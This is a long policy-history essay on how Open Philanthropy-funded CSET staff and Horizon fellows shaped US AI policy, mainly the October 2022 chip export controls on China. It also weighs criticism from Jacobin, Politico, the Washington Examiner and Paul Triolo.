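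Her complaint suggests a cause other than the funder. Some effective altruists think that people who move to Washington to work on AI policy adopt the city's view of China, because few people there listen to anyone who believes AI will be very powerful but sees no urgency about beating China. If so, the money influenced policy by placing people in Washington, where their surroundings changed their views. This explanation is plausible but rests on impressions, and it fits Khan poorly, because he was proposing strict controls within a year of the centre's opening.

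### Output since 2025

Toner took over as interim executive director in September 2025. She told Wiblin that she was happy to talk about competition with China but not about a race, because a race has a finish line and it is far from clear that AI has one. She said that treating AI as winner-take-all makes some risky decisions look obviously right. Few leaders of Washington think tanks have rejected the race framing so directly.

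The centre's publications focus more on the rivalry. Its researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military and found newer vendors alongside the traditional state-owned contractors. According to CSET, the study informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China and led to a conference where the main speaker was John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China. An earlier event was titled *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*. Hannas's team published several reports on what it regards as China's aggressive pursuit of AGI by routes that American companies neglect. Toner, however, doubts that China's leaders expect AGI any time soon.

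CSET also still works on chips. According to CSET, Sam Bresnick, a research fellow, contributed to an article on how Nvidia's partners in China had supplied organisations linked to the Chinese military. Nvidia is a very small donor to CSET, giving less than $15,000 in 2025.

CSET still works on AI safety. Its autumn newsletter (CSET, 2025) lists a report on the mechanisms of AI harm, which draws lessons from past incidents, and another on how to govern the most advanced systems. In the summer of 2025 the centre held a closed workshop on AI that automates AI research. This prospect worries people who fear losing control of the technology, because each generation of systems could help to build the next with less human involvement. The participants disagreed strongly, but the organisers recorded where they unexpectedly agreed and what data might settle the remaining disagreements.

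Toner plans more work in 2026 on the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI by American military and intelligence agencies, and the security and governance of frontier AI. New gifts from the foundation had stopped by 2025, at least according to the published list, but the centre was still producing both kinds of work. If that continues once the old grants are spent, it will be evidence that the people the foundation chose in 2019 mattered more than its continuing payments.

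## The October 2022 chip export controls

Critics who say Open Philanthropy's money produced hawkishness mainly cite a rule the Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022. The rule denied China the best AI chips and the machines to make them, and several of the White House officials who designed it had come from CSET. Whether the money mattered depends on what those officials added to a policy that already had other supporters, and on whether they acted out of fear of an AI catastrophe or for more ordinary reasons.

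### What the rule did

The rule restricted chips, the equipment for making chips, and the work of Americans at Chinese chip factories.

*Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains the two thresholds that the Bureau of Industry and Security set for chips. One was a processing-power score of 4,800, and the other was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips working together. A chip that reached both thresholds needed a licence for China, which the bureau would normally refuse. Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, reached both. Nvidia then designed versions for China with slower connections, the A800 and H800, and sold them until October 2023, when the bureau dropped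 the interconnect test and banned them too.

The bureau also applied the controls to chips made in foreign factories. It used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods that other countries make with American technology or software. Three weeks later, at the Center for a New American Security event *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), Estevez, who ran the bureau, explained that a Chinese company could no longer design an advanced chip, have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make it and ship it home.

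The equipment controls applied to factories in China making processors of 16 to 14 nanometres or below, working-memory chips with features of 18 nanometres or less, or storage chips with 128 layers or more, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Estevez said that China could go on making chips of 28 nanometres and above, "things for washing machines and the like". The bureau also restricted the parts that Chinese companies would need to build chipmaking equipment themselves. It would consider licences case by case for factories in China that belonged to companies from the United States or friendly countries.

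The restrictions on individuals came as a surprise. American citizens and green card holders now needed a licence to help China develop or produce the most advanced chips, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) identifies this group as "U.S. persons". Estevez said he was targeting people who made decisions or worked on the production lines, not "the billing clerk".

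The official reasons for the controls were military and humanitarian. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and track its own citizens. It mentions AI often, including China's goal of leading the world in the field by 2030, but its statement of reasons does not mention AGI or loss of control over AI.

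The rule was milder than CSET's published proposals on equipment and much harsher on chips, which matters for the argument about influence. Saif Khan had wanted to block printing machines for chips of 45 nanometres and below, whereas the bureau left Chinese factories free to make chips well below that size. Khan and Carrick Flynn had wanted to keep selling China advanced chips for peaceful use, but the bureau would by default refuse licences for sales to any buyer in the country.

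### From CSET to the White House

Two long pieces of journalism and a think-tank study reconstruct how the controls came about. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* (2025) draws on more than ten former officials and experts. A September 2025 account in The Wire China, a business magazine, draws on more than two dozen current and former officials. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026) is a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. All three rely on people who worked on the policy and may exaggerate their own foresight, but the accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

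Four people from CSET went to the White House. Jason Matheny, its founding director, oversaw technology policy for both the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Tarun Chhabra became the council's senior director for technology and national security. In February 2020 he had co-written a report urging the United States and its allies to coordinate the terms on which they sold leading AI chips to China. Ben Buchanan had argued in August 2020 that computing power was a key input to AI and that Washington was running out of time to restrain China's access to it. Khan joined as well. They worked closely with Chris McGuire, a State Department official who had not been at CSET but had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018.

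According to The Wire China, they had instructions to begin work on controls for chipmaking machines during Biden's transition. The council's most senior committee had approved an internal technology strategy by the summer of 2021, and an initial plan for the controls was ready by the end of that year. Biden signed off on it in early 2022. Estevez, who headed the bureau that issued the rule, took up his post only that spring, after the main decision. Chhabra and Matheny then told him over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help.

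The early plan covered machines. WIRED reports that the White House team extended it to the chips themselves during 2021, because Chinese developers could otherwise buy the best ones from American companies. A theory about AI changed the team's minds, as McGuire explained in 2026 on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He and his colleagues expected the scaling laws to hold, meaning that AI would keep improving steeply as developers put more computing power into it. Some were certain, while McGuire thought it a strong possibility but no guarantee. This was a year or more before ChatGPT, when few people outside the AI companies believed the scaling laws would hold.

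If the theory was right, a small restriction early on would have a large effect later. The theory also undermined the old policy of keeping China a generation or two behind, because enough older chips, working together, would soon match the newest ones. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced the change three weeks before the rule appeared, saying the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

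Officials gave WIRED different accounts of their motives. Some had AGI explicitly in mind, while others worried about propaganda, hacking and biological weapons. Still others said their concern was hardly about AI at all, and pointed to reports that a Chinese company had used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped develop hypersonic missiles. Chivvis and Hsia put more weight on AGI and write that officials saw restrictions as essential to winning the race to it. Buchanan's 2020 work, which predates the controls and so can't reflect hindsight, supports the claim that computing power was already central to the group's thinking.

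The officials who thought about AGI mostly feared that China would get it first. By these accounts, they did not argue that slowing China would leave more time to prevent AI from escaping human control. Holden Karnofsky had warned that people would overrate this competition frame. Effective altruists and these officials both believe that AI might become enormously powerful, but people can believe that without favoring caution.

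Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that he had taken the possibility of transformative AI very seriously in office, and that early demonstrations of the technology had made an impression on him. He divided the subject into security, economic, social and existential questions. He said he took the existential questions seriously but found them "too imponderable at the moment" to be his focus. He also said that he did not want a cold war and that competition with China needed guardrails.

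### The fight over where to draw the line

Most administration officials accepted some controls but disagreed about how far they should go. The National Security Council, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department wanted strict ones. Commerce, the Treasury and the trade representative's office resisted, the Treasury most loudly. Estevez recalled that the White House wanted to restrict more items than his department, which is also responsible for promoting trade. "Look, Tarun and I argued all the time," he told WIRED, but they agreed on the direction.

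Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. They reasoned that China would catch up anyway, and that a cut-off would push it to build its own chip industry and leave Washington without leverage. In 2020, Khan and Flynn had made nearly the same case for selling China chips, although they wanted to withhold chipmaking machines. On this point, the Treasury was closer to CSET's published position than CSET's former staff were.

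Biden sided with the National Security Council. He told his team to keep the controls narrow, but on technological competition with China in general he told them to "Go for the jugular". Chivvis and Hsia report that he thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. Sullivan's slogan for the compromise was "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a few technologies. One former senior official complained that the phrase meant too many things to too many people.

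Two outside pressures also affected the timing. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and a week of military exercises. The reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger", an official told Chivvis and Hsia. Later that month the administration privately told Nvidia that it could not ship its best chips to China without a licence.

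The Commerce Department continued to argue over the controls afterwards. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo supported some tightening in 2023, but her department also proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equivalent to the A800. The other agencies and the White House rejected the proposal. Raimondo called the effort to hold China back "a fool's errand" at the end of Biden's term.

Estevez was a willing partner. He had spent more than three decades at the Pentagon and had no connection with CSET in any of these accounts. He said that letting an adversary use American technology went "against the grain" for him, and Raimondo had recruited him partly for that outlook.

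### Jacobin's charge against CSET

In a May 2023 Jacobin article, *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, Jacob Davis blamed longtermists for the controls, which many commentators were attributing to protectionism and hostility to China. He pointed out that Matheny had urged the House Budget Committee in September 2020 to seek multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment, and that Khan had told the Senate in March 2021 that controls would help ensure that democracies led in advanced chips. Both men, he added, then held White House posts from which they could act on this advice. Davis also named Kevin Wolf, a senior fellow at CSET, who praised the rule to Congress after it came out.

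Later reporting supports much of this and in some respects strengthens Davis's case in Jacobin. Davis did not know that the group had begun work during the transition. He thought Khan and Wolf were the most significant advocates apart from Matheny, but former officials told both WIRED and The Wire China that Chhabra was central because he had the skill and persistence to bring the departments together. Gregory Allen, a chip-policy specialist at CSIS, told The Wire China that CSET and the congressional commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the question.

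But Wolf is a poor example. He ran export administration at Commerce from 2010 to 2017, before he joined CSET, so the centre did not supply his expertise. Davis also found longtermist concerns in the rule's references to nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and surveillance, but these are standard concerns for any defence ministry. The rule tightened existing restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations, four of which had been blacklisted for suspected nuclear work since 2015, four years before CSET opened.

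The stronger claim that Jacobin made in 2024, that CSET in effect directed the controls, fails because neither WIRED nor The Wire China reports any instruction from the centre or from Open Philanthropy. CSET's former staff had to persuade Sullivan, several departments and the president, and they went against the centre's best-known advice on selling chips. A narrower but still serious charge remains, that a foundation paid for a place where people with similar views about computing power could meet and develop a policy, and a new administration then hired a group of them.

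### Triolo's account of how a safety idea became a China policy

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo traces the ideas further back. He starts with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose Future of Humanity Institute was an early home of research on existential risk. Bostrom had written about whether AI developers should share their work openly and the strategic effects of doing so. In 2018 *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others, examined how criminals, terrorists or governments might misuse AI and identified computing power as a key factor. Clark later co-founded Anthropic. Compute governance grew out of such work and at first concerned misuse by anyone.

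According to Triolo, this general concern narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to China, as the authoritarian state that might misuse AI or, worse, reach AGI first and gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom had used the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to think about open and closed development, not great-power rivalry. Triolo says that former CSET officials combined the concern about China with another idea popular in Washington, that the United States should exploit chokepoints in global supply chains, and that they heavily influenced Sullivan.

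Triolo's outline is plausible, and it explains why an export rule has thresholds suited to the training of large AI models. But compute governance focused on China earlier than he says. Khan proposed denying China the chip-printing machines in December 2019, and Flynn, who had come from GovAI, joined him in April 2020. At least within CSET, there was never a long period in which compute governance was neutral between countries. Triolo also cites no document or witness showing that any official came to the chip controls through Bostrom. The chokepoint idea didn't have to come from AI safety either, since the Trump administration had just used a chokepoint against Huawei.

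Triolo's larger complaint is that the controls have cost companies hundreds of billions of dollars, prompted China to restrict its exports of critical minerals, and made an international agreement on AI safety unattainable, because no safeguards can work without China. He also fears that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. Triolo is a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, where he leads work on technology policy, so he sees the controls partly from a business perspective. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, he argues that controls meant for a few critical technologies have spread to much of the chip industry.

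The rule harmed US-China diplomacy but did not end it. Chivvis and Hsia count the October rule, with the Ukraine war and Pelosi's visit, among the three disputes that brought relations to a crisis in late 2022. Five weeks after the rule, Biden met Xi Jinping in Bali, and they agreed to resume talks on climate and other subjects.

### The argument from safety to chip denial

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe can argue for the October rule as follows. More computing power makes AI more capable, and a few companies in a few friendly countries make the chips that supply it and the machines that make those chips. Withholding the chips and machines from China slows its progress and lengthens the American lead. American developers then have more time to make their systems safe, because no rival is close enough to force the pace. Denying China chips therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe.

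The idea that computing power drives AI capability was a bet in 2021, and events have mostly supported it. The main challenge came in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model despite the controls. Sebastian Mallaby, the journalist who interviewed McGuire and had supported the controls in 2022, said this gave him doubts. McGuire replied that a modest number of chips could still produce a good model, and that the controls would hurt more as the cost of training rose.

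McGuire also defended the policy by its expected payoff. He and his colleagues thought it would be very valuable if chips turned out to matter greatly, and worth having even if they didn't. This argument works only if being wrong would do little damage. Triolo thinks the damage would be enormous, and the two men disagree more about this than about any technical question of scaling.

Everyone in the debate accepts that a few companies control the supply, but they disagree about how long this will last. The Treasury expected China to replace the foreign suppliers, while research at CSET and at the congressional commission suggested that China would find this very hard because it lacked the expertise to build the machines. In September 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which was much more advanced than the rule was meant to let China produce.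 The phone embarrassed the administration, but it does not quite refute Khan's prediction that China would fail to build competitive printing machines, because SMIC had used older imported ones and printed each layer in several passes.

Mallaby put China three to six months behind the United States in 2026 and thought that such a short gap mattered less than how quickly each country put AI to use. McGuire agreed that putting AI to use mattered but said that a lead of 18 to 24 months would be decisive. He believed that without the controls China would have built some of the world's largest data centres. He also conceded that smuggling and the use of American cloud services had weakened the controls. Officials have spent much of the time since 2022 trying to close such loopholes.

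Only the claim that a lead gives time for safety work is specific to effective altruism, and it is the weakest of the claims. The others are enough for a conventional hawk, who wants the lead for reasons other than safety. McGuire listed better logistics and battlefield decisions, an advantage in cyber operations, and economic gains. A lead makes AI safer only if the country that has it slows down at some point, and the October rule did not require American companies to do so. Triolo argues that the controls instead make AI less safe, because a rival that feels shut out has less reason to cooperate and more reason to hurry. He quotes Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei has since become a strong supporter of the controls.

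### Other causes of the controls

The first Trump administration had already tried nearly every tool that Biden's officials used. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, which requires a licence for sales to the companies on it. That failed because suppliers could ship from outside the United States, so in 2020 the administration applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which stopped TSMC from making its chips. It also put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. McGuire has said that he and his colleagues expanded the Huawei logic from denying one company any chips to denying a whole country certain chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on the Western controls against the Soviet bloc, also contrasts Trump's restrictions on particular firms with Biden's dramatic expansion.

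The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence publicly endorsed the policy, and its endorsement owed little to philanthropy. Congress had ordered the study, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission. Its final report in 2021 recommended that the US and its allies coordinate controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. According to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase*, in the American Journal of International Law, the commission warned that an adversary with better semiconductors could in time "gain the upper hand in every domain of warfare".

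Jacobin treats the commission as part of the same network because Matheny was a member and Schmidt has given money to longtermist causes. Matheny's membership means that the commission and CSET were not fully independent sources of advice. But Schmidt is a doubtful longtermist, as several effective altruists objected after reading the article. He has publicly worried about AI but has also done a great deal to speed it up. The commission's report went no further than CSET's papers. It recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China, the standard that Sullivan abandoned in September 2022.

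Military concerns were older still. In 2016 the National Security Agency and the Energy Department warned that losing the lead in semiconductors would severely compromise national security. The Pentagon did not need a foundation to alert it to military threats. Chivvis and Hsia report that it thought China's forces were catching up and wanted to deny them the best processors. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI, told The Wire China that the military rationale was a "nice lie" and that the real aim was economic competition. Estevez denied this when asked at CNAS about the harm to China's economy, and said the bureau had targeted only the top end of the chip business.

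Congress did not design the rule, but it had made the rule politically easier to adopt. Members of both parties welcomed the rule, and many Republicans wanted more. The CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, had also passed with votes from both parties and set aside about $52 billion for the American chip industry. By April 2022, Bateman (2022), in *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”*, already saw a partial separation of the two countries' technology well under way, and thought Washington was more likely to do too much than too little.

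### What the funded staff changed

The US would very probably have imposed strict controls on chipmaking machines without anyone from CSET. Trump's officials had started on them, the commission had recommended them, the Pentagon wanted them, and no faction in Congress was defending sales to SMIC. CSET's contribution was technical. Without Khan's papers, officials might have repeated the early mistake with Huawei by writing controls that suppliers could easily avoid.

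By contrast, a ban on selling AI chips to the whole of China looks unlikely in October 2022 without Chhabra and his colleagues. It needed officials who believed, before ChatGPT, that computing power would decide who led in AI, and who were willing to override Nvidia and the Treasury because of that belief. Most of the people known to have pushed for the ban had worked at CSET. McGuire had not, so the belief did not depend entirely on the centre, but he would have had a harder time winning the argument alone.

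Without the funded staff, the controls might still have come a year or two later, once ChatGPT had made the case for them obvious. By then Chinese companies would have bought H100s in large numbers, and Nvidia would have had a bigger business to defend. The staff probably affected when the controls came and how broad they were, even if some restriction was coming anyway.

Open Philanthropy's share of that effect is harder to estimate. The foundation chose Matheny, his centre hired Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan, and Biden's team then recruited all four. Some of them would surely have found government jobs from other think tanks. None of the evidence suggests that the grant taught them to distrust China. The grant gave them salaries, colleagues and time to work out what to do about chips while their party was out of power. The chip ban they later secured was harsher than anything Khan and Flynn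 had recommended in work the foundation funded.

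## Fellows and academics placed in government

Ben Buchanan worked in the Biden White House while Georgetown kept paying his salary. He was on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies temporarily borrow people from universities, state governments and nonprofits. In 2022 Open Philanthropy funded a second route into government, a fellowship that the Horizon Institute for Public Service now runs. Horizon trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and helps them find temporary posts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics describe both routes as ways for a donor to install its own people in government. How fair that is depends on who paid, chose and directed each person.

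### Buchanan's loan from Georgetown

The Act leaves who pays to negotiation. OES's *IPA Toolkit*, a guide for federal managers, says the agency may pay all, some or none of the cost of a placement, and the person remains an employee of the home institution. An academic on a paid sabbatical, for example, may cost the government nothing. An older official guide, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, notes that people on these placements are subject to federal conflict-of-interest laws and may supervise federal employees. According to OPM, the government's human resources office, agencies have decided for themselves since 1997 which outside organisations qualify, and they no longer have to send OPM the agreements. This makes it hard for outsiders to find out who pays for a placement.

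Jason Matheny, who worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, brought Buchanan in from CSET, where Buchanan directed the project on cybersecurity and AI. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. The Washington Examiner learned this through a freedom of information request and published it in April 2026. Taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, therefore paid for his White House work, though the foundation had previously funded CSET.

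Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper cautioned that his ties to CSET did not mean the centre or its donors dictated his opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them. It also noted the usual complaint that such funding gives the preferences of the wealthy more weight in policy debates. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had gone further, accusing such appointees of shaping policy for their organisations' funders.

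The article also suggests a conflict of interest involving Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz invested in the company in early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Buchanan then helped restrict chip sales to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep the controls. According to the article, the administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports".

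This account combines two separate rules. The controls on China that Buchanan helped to design date from October 2022. The Trump administration withdrew a different rule, the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited sales of advanced chips to most countries. The Commerce Department issued that rule in January 2025, in Biden's last days in office, and dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The department left the October 2022 controls in place.

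A conflict of interest on Buchanan's part would be easier to argue over the later diffusion rule than over the 2022 controls. While he and his colleagues were planning those controls, Anthropic was a new company with nothing on sale, and he had published his argument about computing power before the company existed. By 2025 Anthropic was a large business with a public position on chip exports. But the documents concern a loan that Matheny arranged by the middle of 2022, and they add no information about how officials wrote the diffusion rule.

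### The Horizon fellowship

Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship in 2021 under its own name. It wanted people with an interest in, or knowledge of, the long-term effects of AI, biosecurity and similar technologies on society, and did not require policy experience. Most successful applicants would train part-time for eight weeks and then have two months to persuade a host to take them. The foundation would pay some fellows directly, through scholarship grants, and others through a think tank or partner organisation. The foundation, the fellow and the host would each have a say in whether the fellow stayed for a second term.

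In January 2022 the foundation set aside $2,869,940 for the first fifteen fellows, or about $191,000 each including training and other costs. According to Open Philanthropy (2022), ten went to think tanks and research groups, among them CSET, Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Three went to the executive branch: one to the Pentagon's policy office, one to the health department and one to the agency that protects civilian computer networks. Two went to Congress, one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one to a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

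Horizon's founders ran this first round as consultants to the foundation and then set up their own organisation. One of them, Remco Zwetsloot, had studied the careers of foreign AI graduates at CSET, and Matheny sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board.

The foundation's influence over the later cohorts is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from unnamed donors. Good Ventures was the largest known donor, but the filings do not show whether it supplied most of the money.

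The programme has grown quickly. Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), says that Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing 35 more, its largest cohort so far. It had also given about 60 other people part-time mentoring and about $400,000 in career grants. For 2027, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), junior fellows receive $78,000, fellows $130,000 and a new grade of senior fellows at least $190,000, with up to two years in post. Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026) describes a separate scheme to send experienced people to executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security. It offered senior fellows $250,000 or more, which is above the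 top of the ordinary civil service pay scale.

Horizon says that the host supervises and directs all of a fellow's work. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and most receive several offers. This makes it hard for the funder to steer fellows' work, because an office can ignore or replace a fellow whose advice it dislikes. It does little to prevent selection, because an office that wants help with a bill on AI risk or chip exports will look for someone who wants to work on it, and Horizon gives it more such people to choose from at no cost to its budget.

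### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which first made the fellowship controversial. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow, who worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows had posts at the Pentagon, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

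The article's main concern was licensing. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had just proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to develop advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could cope with such a system, so it would entrench them. Two of the companies likely to benefit, OpenAI and Anthropic, had financial links to Moskovitz or his foundation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped to write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the fear of catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and worried that it would crowd out attention to the harms AI was already doing.

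Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups. The criticism also fits Anthropic poorly, because its co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, saying it looked like picking winners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing.

Two specialists in government ethics objected to the arrangement itself. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that only looked independent.

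Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even in the first round. Levine's statement is hard to reconcile with the 2021 advertisement, in which the foundation told applicants that outside advisers would help it review them, although the consultants may have done the work in its name. Politico also found a document from August 2022 in which the foundation said it would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" and promised to value ideological diversity.

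Even without screening, the recruiting favours people who already care about such risks. The effective altruism movement's own website advertised the 2026 Horizon Fellowship. Universities with no link to the movement also advertise it, so the applicant pool is probably broader than in 2021.

Politico's claim that fellows were helping to write AI laws has less support. Photographs show at least two of them, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich, at a closed Senate meeting with technology executives in September 2023. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow had worked on the licensing plan. The plan never became law, and it had other backers, including Altman. Young's office said its fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology and had little to do with AI.

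Politico also wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows nonprofits to pay fellows on Capitol Hill, and the Washington Examiner later repeated this. The text of the Act on govinfo gives little support for the claim. Its definition of a federal agency covers the executive branch and legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but does not name the offices of members or committees. Congressional fellowships are much older than Horizon, but the Act, which covered Buchanan's loan, is probably not their legal basis.

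### What fellows did on AI risk and on China

Two years after Politico's article, critics had shifted their attention to chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* examined the fellowship as a source of support for export controls. The table combines its findings with Politico's.

| Host | What is known of the fellow's work |
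|---|---|
| Senator Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI; the office would not discuss the licensing plan |
| Senator Heinrich (Democrat) | AI, under the supervision of senior staff |
| Senator Rounds (Republican) | AI; the office did not comment |
| Senator Young (Republican) | Biosecurity, with limited work on AI policy |
| House Science Committee | AI, including innovation and American competitiveness |
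| Senate Commerce Committee | Mostly the CHIPS and Science Act; the committee later hired the fellow |
| House Foreign Affairs Committee | Support for export controls |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Research on whether export controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks |
| Senator Jim Banks (Republican) | Not known; his office was working on chip exports at the time |

The list is a poor sample, because Politico was looking for fear of catastrophe and the Examiner for chip controls, but it does show that fellows worked on both subjects. The post at the Bureau of Industry and Security is the most interesting, because the fellow, a data scientist, was studying a hawkish policy as a remedy for a catastrophic risk. Critics say the funder's money created this link between hawkishness and catastrophic risk, but this was one person's research, and there is no evidence that it changed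 a rule. Both he and the fellow at the Foreign Affairs Committee received offers to stay in government.

The case of Banks is weaker. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. His staff had earlier worked with the staff of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about Nvidia's business in China. A Horizon fellow was in his office when it drafted the letters, but Banks did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had any part in the bill. Banks was a prominent China hawk before then, and may well have wanted a fellow to help with what he already meant to do.

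Horizon's fellows cannot have caused the October 2022 controls. Biden approved the plan in early 2022, when the first fellows were just starting work, and none of the fifteen went to the National Security Council or the Commerce Department. Any effect on China policy must have come later, as officials closed loopholes and Congress took up its own bills.

By 2026 the list of past hosts included the Commerce Department and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which is known for its hard line on Beijing. It also included the Carnegie Endowment, which published Chivvis and Hsia's study of the controls. According to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026), the select committee has a team of technology staff but cannot amend bills or send them to the House floor, so a fellow there works more on oversight and argument than on legislation. The Examiner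 counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A person close to Horizon told it that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Horizon's training now covers competition with China. In 2026 Horizon announced a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Harvard's *AI Innovation and Security Policy Workshop* (2026) lists global technological competition, export controls and China's AI industry among the topics, alongside cybersecurity, jobs, free speech and child protection. The rapid response scheme listed expertise in US-China policy among the many kinds of experience it would accept. Neither programme looks like a campaign for chip controls, though both would prepare someone to work on them.

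### Other sponsored placements

Outside organisations have long paid for people to work in Congress and the agencies. Open Philanthropy named two such programmes as models, TechCongress, which sends technologists to Capitol Hill, and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports 130 placements in Congress, more than Horizon had made in all its branches by the start of 2026. Thirty of those fellows became full-time congressional staff, and five more were about to. More than 90% of Horizon's alumni have moved into full-time policy or government work, but that figure includes jobs at think tanks and agencies, so it is not comparable with the TechCongress rate.

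Many fellows work on subjects far from their sponsor's interests, or on no particular subject, but others work on subjects close to those interests. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body for nuclear scientists and engineers, also pays for fellows in Congress. ANS's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* describes the work of two of them on the ADVANCE Act, a law meant to speed up the licensing of new reactors. Stretton's rule would bar them too. If Horizon's fellows are improper because their sponsor cares about AI policy, much of what scientific societies have done in Congress is also improper.

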